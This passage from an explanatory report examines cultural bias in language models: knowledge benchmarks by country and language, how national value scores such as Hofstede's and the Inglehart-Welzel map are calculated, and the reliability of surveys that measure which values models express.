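Liu and colleagues found a second problem when they asked GPT-4o to predict whether people from a country would agree with a given rule. The model had mostly avoided stereotypes in its own rules, but they reappeared in these predictions. Trying to make a moderator more local by asking a model what Iranians, say, would find offensive could therefore introduce stereotypes.

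### Everyday knowledge

Everyday knowledge has been measured more than the other domains. It also has the most quoted result, scores of 79% for American culture and 12% for Ethiopian culture, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites. The scores come from *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which tested 16 models with 500 short questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work in each of 16 countries or regions.

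Two features of the study make the contrast look starker than a difference in cultural knowledge alone would. The figures are averages over all 16 models, including weak ones. Also, the American questions were in English and the Ethiopian questions were in Amharic, which has much less text online, so a model could know what Ethiopians eat for breakfast and still fail to understand the question.

Ousidhoum and colleagues later put the same questions to GPT-4.1. It correctly answered 80.2% of the American questions, 35.4% of the Ethiopian questions in Amharic, and 42.2% of the Ethiopian questions in English. Switching to English removed about 7 points of the 45-point gap, so most of the gap for this model must have some other cause.

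GPT-4.1 did worse in English than in French on questions about France, answering 67.4% correctly compared with 78.6%. On questions about Ireland, it did better in English, with 60% correct compared with 41% in Irish. Myung and colleagues had already noticed that models tend to do better in the local language when it is well represented in their training data, and better in English otherwise.

The wrong answers also suggest gaps in knowledge. Myung and colleagues examined a sample of GPT-4's errors and classed 48% of those about Ethiopia as stereotypical. When asked about food in West Java, the model kept answering "seblak", a famous local dish. It often described South Korean life when the question was about North Korea, and it invented a basketball star for Azerbaijan.

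The percentages are less reliable than they look. A model's answer counted as correct if it matched any answer given by about five local people, and those people often disagreed. On average, only 3.16 out of 5 chose the most popular answer, so a sixth local person would also have given some answers that counted as wrong. Software did the matching, and it has trouble with languages in which words take many forms. One team in Ousidhoum and colleagues' competition had people check its system's Persian answers, and the checkers scored the system 18 percentage points higher than the software had.

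The original questions are also no longer a fair test. They have been public since 2024. One competing system scored 97.8% on the Ethiopian questions in Amharic and 100% on the Chinese questions in Chinese, but averaged 59.5% on newly collected data from other countries, the same as plain GPT-4.1. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that developers trained some recent models on the original questions.

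Multiple-choice questions produce much higher scores. GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7% on the new multiple-choice questions. It scored 84.9% for Morocco, compared with 43.4% for short answers in English. Picking the Moroccan snack from a list of four is easier than naming one. Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, using a test checked by native speakers of Igbo, a Nigerian language. They found that fluency in the language and knowledge of the culture were quite separate, and that multiple choice can make pattern-matching look like understanding.

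#### Recent models

Newer models know considerably more, but the unevenness remains. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local school, university and licensing exams. It separates questions with the same answer everywhere, such as mathematics, from three kinds that involve a place. The first kind depends on local rules, such as the speed limit. The second covers well-documented facts about a region, and the third covers facts recorded mainly in local sources, such as the names of folk instruments.

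Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly answered 79.7% of all the questions in their original languages, GPT-5.5 77.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 74.5%. Every model did worse on facts from local sources than on well-documented regional facts, by an average of 14.5 points for the four leading commercial models.

Romanou and colleagues also translated every question into English, which lets readers compare weak language skills with missing knowledge. The table shows accuracy in the original language and in English for two of the four kinds of question. The last column is the original language's advantage on local facts minus its advantage on questions that have the same answer everywhere.

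| | Same answer everywhere: original / English | Local facts: original / English | Extra advantage on local facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% / 75.5% | 75.2% / 63.3% | 6.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% / 76.0% | 72.5% / 63.4% | 6.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% / 76.0% | 67.0% / 60.8% | 5.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.7% / 66.8% | 45.3% / 45.6% | 9.8 points |

The three commercial models answer local questions less accurately when the questions are translated into English. Llama, an older and weaker model, does about equally well on local facts in both languages. But on neutral questions it does much worse in other languages than in English, so its equal results on local facts probably mask an advantage to asking in the local language.

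Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, studied this effect in about 80 models and 13 languages. They estimated each model's ability on a scale that allows for how hard the questions are. If a model has ability *θ* and a question has difficulty *b*, the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*))).

They then calculated

knowledge gap = (*θ* local − *θ* English, on cultural questions) − (*θ* local − *θ* English, on neutral questions).

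On neutral questions, the models were weaker in the local language by 0.79 on average. A drop of that size turns a 70% chance of a correct answer into about 51%. For Telugu and Nepali, the average difference was −1.22 on neutral questions but only −0.27 on cultural ones, so the knowledge gap was +0.95 in favour of the local language. This gap was positive in 98% of all combinations of model and language. Zhang and colleagues infer that models often have local knowledge, but their weak command of the language hides it.

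Translation may account for part of this result. The neutral questions were translated from an English test into the other languages, while the cultural questions were written in the local language and translated into English. If translation makes questions a little harder, it lowers local-language scores on the neutral questions and English scores on the cultural ones, and both effects widen the knowledge gap. Native speakers checked the English versions, which should limit the problem. Romanou and colleagues' figures are less affected because both kinds of question began in the local language, and they still show the advantage. However, questions about folk instruments are probably harder to translate than questions about algebra.

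AI models still serve some communities very poorly. For *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 167 native speakers wrote riddles for 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country. In one German riddle, the solver must name "the German 9/11", meaning 9 November, which Germans call the day of fate. The best of 28 model set-ups solved 79.4% of the riddles overall, but none solved more than 22% of those in Lumasaba, a Ugandan language, or in Mongondow, an Indonesian one. Translating the riddles from five of the hardest communities into English closed only about a fifth of the gap to communities with widely used languages.

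That fifth could be too low, since a translation may lose a clue. The gap could also depend partly on who the writers were. Most communities had only one or two, and a community whose writer likes obscure riddles will look badly served.

The gap also depends on the size of the model. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tested whether models know enough about a language to help teach young children to read it. The leading models scored above 90% in both English and Kiswahili. Models small enough to run on a phone or tablet averaged 47% in English and 24% in Kiswahili. Schools with little money or connectivity would be most likely to use these smaller models.

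### Telling cultural bias from other causes

The same few alternatives to cultural bias recur in all these domains, and each has a check that a careful evaluator can run.

| Other possible cause | How it can look like cultural bias | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Language | A model knows the answer but misreads a question in Amharic | Ask in both languages, and include neutral questions for comparison |
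| Recording | Speech recognition garbles one accent more than another | Rescore transcripts that people have corrected by hand |
| Choice of people | Students in one country compete with experienced workers in another | Match the groups on age, education and experience |
| Choice of questions | One community's only writer prefers hard riddles | Use several writers, and have local people attempt the questions |
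| Marking | Software rejects a correct Persian answer because of its word ending | Have native speakers mark a sample |
| Leaked tests | A model has already seen the questions for some countries | Write new questions for every country |
| Real skill | One group is better prepared for this particular job | Compare scores with results on a work task |

These checks can conflict. Matching Indian and British applicants on fluency in English, for example, would remove language as an explanation but select an unusual group of Indians. Statistical controls have a similar limit. In *Invisible Filters*, 0.44 points of the hireability gap remained after controlling for the measured features of language, and age or experience could account for them as easily as culture.

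An experiment that changes only one thing can identify the cause more directly. Schmid Mast and colleagues did this with human recruiters and an actor, and testing a language model the same way would take few resources. The evaluator writes two versions of each interview with identical achievements, one modest and one self-promoting, and compares the scores. If the modest version scores 0.3 points lower for Indian and British applicants alike, the scorer penalises the modest style regardless of the applicant's country.

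To tell whether that penalty is an error, the evaluator also needs a measure of merit. Suppose applicants from countries A and B who all scored 0.55 attempt a trial task, and 60% from A and 80% from B pass. The scorer is then underrating people from B. If 60% pass in both groups, a score of 0.55 means the same thing in both countries, even if applicants from B have lower scores on average. The employer has to include applicants who failed the interview as well as those who passed, because the scorer may have wrongly rejected some of those who failed.

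## How a national value score is made

An employer with trial-task results could use them to correct the interview scorer, but the proposed remedy uses a number from a published table. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) lists Hofstede's scores for nine countries, including individualism scores of 91 for the United States, 48 for India and 46 for Japan. Hofstede calculated these scores from employees' answers to a questionnaire, and what an engineer can do with them depends on how he calculated them.

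### From IBM questionnaires to dimensions

Hofstede joined IBM in 1965 as a manager of personnel research and ran an opinion survey in more than 70 of its national subsidiaries, according to an online Geert Hofstede exhibition. Staff filled in over 100,000 questionnaires. Among other things, they rated how important job features such as training or time for their family were to them.

IBM staff were suitable for comparing countries because they did similar jobs for the same firm. Hofstede sorted them into seven occupational categories so that he could compare engineers in one country with engineers in another. *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025) reports that his 1980 book included a country only if it had at least eight respondents in at least four categories. Forty countries qualified, and he later relaxed the rule to add ten more,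 with between 56 and 132 respondents each. The total of 100,000 is therefore a poor guide to how many people any one score is based on.

In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, Hofstede recalls that he first analysed individuals' answers, as his training in psychology had taught him, and struggled to make sense of them. The data became much clearer when he averaged the answers within each country and compared the averages. He then looked for questions whose averages rose and fell together across countries, and each such group of questions became a dimension. He notes that answers to the same questions usually do not rise and fall together among individuals and may even show the reverse pattern.

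The IBM data produced four dimensions. In a 2014 keynote, Hofstede explained that the result depends on what the questionnaire asks. The psychologist Michael Harris Bond had Chinese colleagues help design a separate survey, which students in 23 countries answered. It produced three dimensions that resembled Hofstede's and a new one, but nothing like his "uncertainty avoidance", because it had no questions on the subject. The IBM survey had missed Bond's new dimension for the same reason. Hofstede adopted it as his fifth, and his colleague Michael Minkov found the sixth in data from the World Values Survey. A high score on each of the six means the following:

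- *Power distance*: less powerful people expect and accept that power is unequal.
- *Individualism*: people look after themselves and their immediate family, not a wider group.
- *Masculinity*: society prizes assertiveness and material success, especially in men, over modesty and quality of life.
- *Uncertainty avoidance*: people feel threatened by unclear or unknown situations.
- *Long-term orientation*: people value thrift and adapting to the future more than tradition and social obligations.
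- *Indulgence*: society lets people satisfy their desires for fun and enjoyment fairly freely.

Modesty appears in the definition of masculinity, not individualism, which complicates the interview remedy. Japan scores 46 on individualism and the United States 91, so an engineer using that dimension would give Japanese applicants a bonus for presumed modesty. Japan scores 95 on masculinity and the United States 62, so an engineer using that dimension instead would presume Japanese applicants were more assertive and deduct points.

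### The formula for individualism

Researchers compute new scores with a later questionnaire, the Values Survey Module, which Hofstede and his colleagues last revised in 2013. It has four questions for each dimension. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) asks people to imagine an ideal job and rate its features from 1, "of utmost importance", to 5, "of very little or no importance". A higher average therefore means people care *less* about that feature. The table shows the four individualism questions with invented averages for two countries.

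| Question | How important is it to have... | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | sufficient time for personal or home life | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 04 | security of employment | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 06 | interesting work | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 09 | a job that family and friends respect | 2.6 | 2.1 |

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, reproduce the formula from the official manual:

individualism = 35(*m*04 − *m*01) + 35(*m*09 − *m*06) + *C*,

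where *m*04 is a country's average answer to question 04, and so on, and *C* is a constant. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, took the same weights and signs from the manual. A country scores high if its people care more about free time and interesting work than about security and a respected job.

Without *C*, country A scores 35 × 0.3 + 35 × 0.7 = 35, and country B scores 35 × (−0.3) + 35 × 0.1 = −7, a difference of 42 points.

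Small changes in the answers make a large difference to the score. If one in five people in country A rated job security one step less important, the average for question 04 would rise from 2.1 to 2.3, and the country's score would rise by 35 × 0.2 = 7 points. A difference of about 0.7 of a step on each of the four questions can put two countries 100 points apart.

Small samples are therefore risky. According to Luther and Brown, the manual sets a minimum of 20 respondents per country, and Gerlach and Eriksson give its recommended number as 50. If answers to each question have a standard deviation of 1 and the four questions vary independently, the standard error of a score is

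35 × √(4/*n*),

where *n* is the number of respondents. This is about 16 points with 20 respondents, 10 with 50 and 3.5 with 400. With 50 people in each country, the 42-point difference above would be clear, but a difference of 10 points could easily be chance.

The formula did not produce the United States' score of 91 because, as Gerlach and Eriksson point out, the published country scores do not come from the revised questionnaires. Hofstede's original individualism scale used six job features. Personal time, freedom and challenging work counted towards individualism, while training, good physical conditions and full use of one's skills counted towards collectivism. Only personal time appears unchanged in the 2013 version.

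Komisarof and Akaliyski trace The Culture Factor's newer individualism scores for 55 countries to a 2015 survey with seven items, on topics such as religious observance, liking to be the boss and punctuality. For 47 more countries, Minkov and a colleague used three World Values Survey questions about whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable. The Culture Factor also replaced its scores for long-term orientation but kept Hofstede's for the other four dimensions, so an engineer who downloads one row of its table gets numbers from several surveys, decades apart.

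### The constant and matched samples

The researcher chooses the constant *C*, which is the same for every country in a study. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (Masoud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two uses for it, one of which is to shift the results into the range from 0 to 100. With *C* = 30, country A would score 65 and country B 23.

The other way to choose *C* is to anchor new results to old ones. Suppose country A is the United States, whose published score is 91. The researcher sets *C* to 91 − 35 = 56, which raises country A to 91 and country B to 49. Country B has moved from 23 to 49 though no one changed an answer, but it is still 42 points below country A.

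A single score is meaningful only in comparison with another. Asseri and Asseri (2026) note in *Calibrated to Whom?* that nobody has reported the constants used in the published country scores. A researcher who gives the questionnaire to a language model and gets a score of 60 therefore cannot tell how close the model is to the American 91. Subtracting one of the model's scores from another removes the unknown constant, because both include it.

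Some adjustments change the differences between countries' scores. Geert Hofstede BV's *Dimension data matrix* includes both the original scores, some of which fall outside the range from 0 to 100, and a version trimmed to that range. Trimming lowers Greece's uncertainty avoidance score from 112 to 100. The United States scores 46 in both versions, so the gap between the two countries shrinks from 66 points to 54.

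Comparisons also require *matched* samples, groups that are alike in everything except nationality. Suppose a researcher surveys students in one country and middle-aged managers in another, and students everywhere rate job security 0.4 of a step less important than managers do. The students' country would score 14 points higher on individualism even if the two cultures were identical. Changing *C* can't correct this, because it shifts both countries' scores equally.

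In a 2013 note, Hofstede criticised a study that ignored this rule. Two researchers had given an Arabic version of an earlier questionnaire to 329 students from seven Arab societies at a university in the United Arab Emirates. They were surprised that the average scores differed from Hofstede's published ones for the Arabic-speaking region, which came from 141 IBM employees surveyed between 1967 and 1973. Hofstede replied that the two groups were so different that only similar scores would have been surprising. He considered the comparison among the seven groups of students more or less valid.

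Hofstede argued that new studies usually reproduce the differences between countries, if not the scores themselves. He also believed that cultures tend to change in parallel, which would keep the old differences valid. His case for using the 1970 scores today depends on both claims, and later researchers have disputed them.

### The Inglehart-Welzel map

A chart named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel places countries by their residents' answers to ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. A different set of five questions mainly determines a country's position on each axis.

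| Traditional versus secular-rational values | Survival versus self-expression values |
|---|---|
| How important is God in your life? | How happy are you? |
| Should children learn obedience and religious faith, or independence and determination? | Can you trust most people? |
| Is abortion ever justifiable? | Is homosexuality ever justifiable? |
| How proud are you of your nationality? | Have you signed a petition, or would you? |
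| Would more respect for authority be a good thing? | Do order and stable prices matter more than free speech and having a say? |

The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top. The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left, where people put physical and economic security first, to self-expression values on the right, where they put more weight on tolerance, trust and taking part in decisions.

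Analysts first *standardise* the answers because the questions use different scales. People rate abortion from 1 to 10 but happiness from 1 to 4, so abortion would otherwise count for more. For each question, analysts subtract the overall average from each answer and divide the result by the standard deviation. If the average answer on abortion is 4 and the standard deviation is 3, an answer of 7 becomes +1.

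They then use *principal component analysis*, a method for summarising many related measurements with a few numbers. For example, suppose two of the questions, on God and abortion, are both scored so that a traditional answer is high, and their correlation is 0.6. Each has a variance of 1 after standardising, so the total variance is 2. Adding the two answers and dividing by √2 gives a new score with a variance of 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. This score keeps 80% of the variation because people who give a traditional answer to one question tend to give one to the other. The remaining 20% is in the difference between the two answers.

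A computer finds the weighted sum of the answers to ten questions that keeps as much of their variation as possible, then a second sum that keeps as much as possible of the rest. Analysts treat the two sums as axes and rotate them so that each lines up with one group of five questions. A country's position is the average of its people's scores on the two axes.

The distance between countries with positions (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂) is

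√((*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*y*₁ − *y*₂)²).

Suppose country A is at (1.0, 0.0) and country B is at (0.8, 1.5). The distance between them is √(0.04 + 2.25), or about 1.5, and nearly all of it is vertical. B's people are much more secular than A's but have similar views on trust and tolerance. A third country at (−0.5, 0.0) would also be 1.5 from A, but all of that distance is horizontal. Its people are about as traditional as A's but put far more weight on security. An engineer who used only the distance would treat the two countries as equally foreign to A and miss that they differ from it in different ways.

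The United States and Japan are rather like A and B. Komisarof and Akaliyski report that the United States scores slightly higher on self-expression, while Japan scores significantly higher on secular-rational values. They quote a conclusion that Inglehart and a co-author reached in 2000, that Americans hold "much more traditional values and beliefs" than people in any equally prosperous society. An interview scorer trained in the United States and used in Japan would be working in a country far from the United States on the map of values, but none of the ten questions is about how people talk about their achievements.

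### Schwartz's and GLOBE's scores

Hofstede found his dimensions in data that IBM had collected for other purposes. The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz instead began with a theory of the problems that every society has to solve, such as how independent people should be of their group. His survey asks people to rate values such as creativity and social order as guiding principles in their lives. The country scores cover three contrasts: autonomy versus embeddedness in a group, egalitarianism versus hierarchy, and mastery of the world versus harmony with it. For his 1994 study, he surveyed teachers and university students in 38 nations.

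Schwartz's survey can also describe individuals, using a separate set of dimensions. Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2011) gave it to managers and professionals in 50 societies and reported results for both individuals and societies.

GLOBE, a research project on leadership led by the American Robert House, surveyed middle managers at local food processing, finance and telecommunications organisations in 62 societies. It scores each society twice on nine dimensions, once for how managers think things *are* and once for how they think things *should be*. Managers might report that people in their society defer to the powerful, but think that people should defer less. An engineer would have to decide which score a system should follow, a choice hidden by Hofstede's single score for power distance.

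The different measures of individualism agree fairly well. Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues compared five of them across 37 countries and reported the correlations in their *Online Supplementary Materials*. Hofstede's scores correlate between 0.70 and 0.79 with Minkov's, GLOBE's, Schwartz's and a combined index from the World Values Survey. Those four correlate with one another between 0.81 and 0.92. An engineer would therefore rank most countries in a similar order with any of the five. But at a correlation of 0.74, the figure for Hofstede and Minkov, a country's position can still change a lot from one measure to the other, as Japan's and the United States' did.

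### What the makers intended, and what the scores predict

Hofstede and his colleagues intended the scores for comparing societies. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module* requires academic users of the questionnaire to compare matched samples from two or more societies, and forbids them from using it to compare organisations, occupations or individuals. Anyone can put their own answers into the formula, but the result would mix their personality with their culture, with no way to separate the two.

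In his BBVA essay, Hofstede complained that researchers often ignored this limit. He cited a review of 180 studies that used his framework, 100 of which had applied the dimensions to individuals. The interview bonus would also apply them to individuals. The engineer would also have to invent a way to convert the 43 points between the United States and India into interview marks, because the points measure differences in survey answers and the formula doesn't include such a conversion.

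Hofstede's main evidence that the scores measure something real is that they correlate with other facts about countries. His 2001 book lists more than 400 significant correlations for the first five dimensions. Individualism correlates with national wealth, faster walking, weaker family ties and more frequent use of the word "I". Power distance correlates with income inequality and political violence, and uncertainty avoidance with more laws and faster driving. Countries that score high on masculinity elect fewer women to parliament, and those with a long-term orientation save more. Indulgence, the sixth dimension, correlates with more participation in sports and smaller police forces.

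These results make it unlikely that the scores are just noise. But the count of 400 is hard to judge without knowing how many comparisons Hofstede tried, and wealth may explain some of the correlations with individualism.

The most relevant finding for the interview comes from work by Hofstede and the personality researcher Robert McCrae on more than 30 countries. Individualism accounted for 39% of the variation between countries in average extraversion, a correlation of about 0.62. If extraverts promote themselves more in interviews, this gives the remedy some support at the level of countries. But individualism leaves the other 61% unexplained, and the figure doesn't cover differences between applicants from the same country.

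## Whose values language models express

Researchers also give these surveys to language models, convert the answers into scores and find the countries whose scores are closest. If a model's answers resemble those of Finns and not Jordanians, people in Jordan who rely on its advice may be getting advice that reflects values different from their own. The method assumes that a questionnaire can measure a model's values as it does a person's, and much recent work tests that assumption.

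### The standard test

Many studies follow the procedure of Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, who later extended their work to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024. It has four steps:

1. Tell the model to respond as "an average human being", without naming a country.
2. Ask it the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, and require a number or one of the listed options as an answer.
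3. Repeat this with ten wordings, such as "typical person" or "world citizen", place each set of answers on the map as if it came from a country, and average the positions.
4. Measure the straight-line distance from that average to each country.

Tao and colleagues tested five GPT models against 107 countries and territories. These are the two nearest and two farthest for three of the models:

| | Nearest | Farthest |
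|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24), Norway (0.58) | Jordan (5.14), Libya (5.04) |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21), Switzerland (0.28) | Jordan (4.34), Libya (4.22) |
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20), Andorra (0.21) | Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) |

GPT-4o's average distance from a country was 2.42. All five models leaned towards self-expression values. Some were more secular and others more traditional, with no trend over time.

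*Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that some World Values Survey questions are more about people's experience than their values. Two of the five questions behind the self-expression axis are about how happy the respondent is and whether they have signed a petition. A model has never had the chance to sign one, so its answer can only reflect what it has learned about how people reply.

In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) had four recent models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) estimate how a population's answers to the ten questions would be distributed. This task has a correct answer, so they could compare the estimates with survey data from 40 countries. Their map uses a smaller scale than the table, and the average country is only 0.40 from the centre.

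When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' estimates were 0.49 to 0.62 away from the average country. Placing every country at the centre of the map would have been more accurate. When the prompt named the country, the error fell to between 0.15 and 0.24. Current models therefore contain a good deal of information about how values differ between countries, but their estimates don't reflect a typical mix of those values when no country is specified. Accuracy also varied by country. The average error was 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five countries with the largest errors.

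### Advice on personal dilemmas

Many users ask chatbots for advice about their families, but few ask them survey-type questions such as how important God is in their lives. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas, including whether to accept an arranged marriage, challenge a manager, or take a job abroad when ageing parents need support. The prompts covered ten countries and were written in English or the local language. Some included a sentence such as "I am from India".

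Two other language models rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). For each dilemma, Jeripity Venkata chose a related World Values Survey question, converted each country's average answer to a scale from 1 to 5, and subtracted the result from the advice rating. A positive difference would mean the advice was more individualist than local values.

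The average gap between the models' advice and local values was +0.76, with GPT-5.4 at +0.92, Claude at +0.89 and Gemini at +0.46. Among countries, Nigeria had the largest gap (+1.85) and Japan the only negative one (−0.43). Among topics, the gap was largest for whether a woman should keep her career after marriage (+1.85), while advice about challenging a manager was slightly more deferential than local values (−0.26). Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models steer most users toward Western individualism, but that their advice for Japan reflects an outdated picture of it as a group-minded society.

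#### Whether advice and survey answers share a scale

These gaps are meaningful only if a 3 for advice and a 3 for a survey answer represent the same degree of individualism. The conversion formula for a country's average *x* is

1 + 4 × (*x* − *min*) / (*max* − *min*),

where the paper describes *min* and *max* as the ends of the survey's answer scale. If so, a country could score exactly 5 only if everyone there gave the most individualist answer possible. Yet Japan scores 5.00 on both divorce and religion, Germany 5.00 on obedience, Mexico 5.00 on authority and China 1.00 on authority. The calculation probably used the lowest and highest averages in some group of countries instead.

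The range used to convert answers to a 1-to-5 scale can greatly change a country's score. Suppose the highest country average on a question with answers from 1 to 10 is 7. That average converts to 1 + 4 × 6/9, or about 3.7, if the range is the full answer scale. It converts to 5 if the range runs from the lowest country average to the highest, which makes the same people look far more individualist.

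This stretching may explain Japan's reversal. The advice to Japanese users had an average rating of about 3.7, nearly the same as the advice to Chinese and Mexican users. Japan's gap is negative because its converted survey score, about 4.1 across the ten dilemmas, is the highest of the ten countries. This leaves a milder finding, that the models gave Japanese and Chinese users about equally individualist advice although Japan ranks well above China on the survey questions.

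The audit may also have used the wrong survey question to measure attitudes to obedience. It cites question 31 of the survey's latest wave, but *EVALUESTEER* (2025) lists the questions about what children should learn, which include obedience, as numbers 7 to 17. The mismatch could also be a labeling error.

Even a perfect conversion would still compare beliefs with advice, and the two can differ. A Nigerian who thinks divorce is rarely justifiable might still tell a miserable friend to leave her husband. The dilemmas also tend to reveal what the writer wants. The woman in the career dilemma says she doesn't want to give up her job, so an adviser who takes her wishes seriously will sound individualist. A fairer standard would be the advice people in each country give on the same dilemmas, rated by the same judges.

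Some of the audit's comparisons don't need a shared scale, because the survey score cancels out. Gemini gave less individualist advice than the other two models on the same prompts. Using the local language instead of English made Claude's advice 0.14 points less individualist and Gemini's 0.14 points more so. The models also seem to adapt to the user's country, since their advice had an average rating of 3.0 for Indian users and 4.2 for Americans. But the judges knew each user's country and may have adjusted their ratings to fit it. Their ratings also correlated with one another at only 0.575, so any single rating is imprecise.

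### Language ability and cultural match

*Multilingual != Multicultural* tested whether models with a better command of a language also match its speakers' values better. It asked models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic. The prompts did not name a country, because real users seldom do. The study then correlated the share of imaginary respondents in favour of each topic with the share of real people in favour.

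For three Gemma models from Google, better language ability went with a closer cultural match in all four languages. For three OpenAI models, this was true only in English. The relationship was not significant in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the more capable models matched local values less well. With three models in each family, one unusual model could change the pattern. Five of the six models were closer to American than to local values when they wrote in Dutch, compared with three in Danish and none in Portuguese.

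A model's consistency predicted its cultural match better than its language ability did. The study measured consistency by correlating a model's answers on the same topics across repeated questions. The models were less consistent than resampled human answers, which correlated between 0.66 and 0.84.

Part of this effect is purely statistical, because random variation in answers weakens their correlation with anything else. The standard formula is

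observed match = true match × √(model's consistency × survey's consistency).

Suppose the true match between each of two models and a population is 0.6, and the survey's consistency is 0.8. A model with a consistency of 0.3 will have an observed match of 0.29, and one with a consistency of 0.7 will have 0.45. The second model looks much closer to the population, although its underlying values are no closer.

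A model's country of origin may also influence the values it expresses. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from an online debating site, including one that governments should ban unpaid internships. On all six Hofstede dimensions, the American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as the two countries' published scores.

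Negru and colleagues' comparison left out every statement on which the Chinese and American models agreed. It is therefore evidence of the direction in which the models differ when they do, but not of how much they differ overall. If they agreed on 250 of the 281 statements, for example, the other 31 would determine the result. The comparison may therefore be compatible with Haslett and colleagues' finding that both groups of models answer more like Americans, although the two results seem to conflict.

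### Three tests of reliability

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) identified three assumptions behind survey tests of models and checked each on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*Stability* means that a model's answers do not depend on trivial features of the question. The researchers took 180 opinion questions and either reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries' answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

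They also tested stability in a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote real cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, to make 100 pairs for each Hofstede dimension. The models then rated the letters while playing a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The role significantly changed their preference between individualist and collectivist letters. Asking the models to give reasons before rating had an even larger effect on some other dimensions, reaching 0.77 for long-term orientation on a scale from −1 to 1.

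Some of these changes could justify a different answer. A career coach might reasonably look for different things from a hiring manager, and having to give reasons might improve a judgment. Reversing the options is no reason for the answer to change. These results give employers a good reason to test a scorer with the exact prompt they will use at work, since results from a slightly different prompt may not carry over.

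*Extrapolability* means that a match with a culture on a few issues predicts a match on others. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six Hofstede dimensions, then regrouped them using fewer dimensions. With only one or two, the new groups resembled the original ones little more than chance would predict. This was true of both the published country scores and the models' answers, so the problem is not specific to AI. GPT-4o's closeness to Finland on two axes is therefore weak evidence that the model would agree with Finns about anything else.

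*Steerability* means that a model can take on a particular culture's views when told to. Khan and colleagues asked the models to answer as people from 15 countries. The average distance between a model's answers and human answers was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries' answers, or 1.94 times with an automatically optimised prompt. On average, then, another country's answers were a better guide to a population's views than the answers of a model told to imitate that population. The current models in Daryani and colleagues' study did far better, but on an easier task. They estimated a population's answers to ten questions, which a map then combined into two coordinates, so errors on separate questions can cancel out.

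#### The missing neutral option

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a report that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. When they offered a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o's answers produced a ranking of countries. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among 11 countries. They conclude that the way researchers ask a question can create a preference.

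A model that gives neutral answers may still favor some values over others. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) make this objection to direct survey questions in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*. They found that a small Llama model refused between 10% and 30% of the questions, depending on the prompt, and that 40% of a small Qwen model's answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10. Developers train models to avoid taking sides, so a score based on such answers may measure caution more than values.

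The better format depends on what the system will do. A model that must choose one of two applicants for the last interview slot has no neutral option, so a forced choice is the more realistic test. A chatbot that answers a question about abortion can lay out several views, so a forced choice would exaggerate its leaning.

### Noise and signal

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) measured how much of a model's position on the map could be noise. They put the ten map questions to 12 models, most of them small, using 30 prompts that combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent. They also repeated one prompt ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices.

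For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (*σ*seed + *σ*prompt) / *σ*culture.

Here *σ*seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers across seeds, and *σ*prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 prompts. The "signal", *σ*culture, is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to the question. If these are 0.4, 1.1 and 1.5 on a ten-point question, the ratio is (0.4 + 1.1)/1.5 = 1. A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

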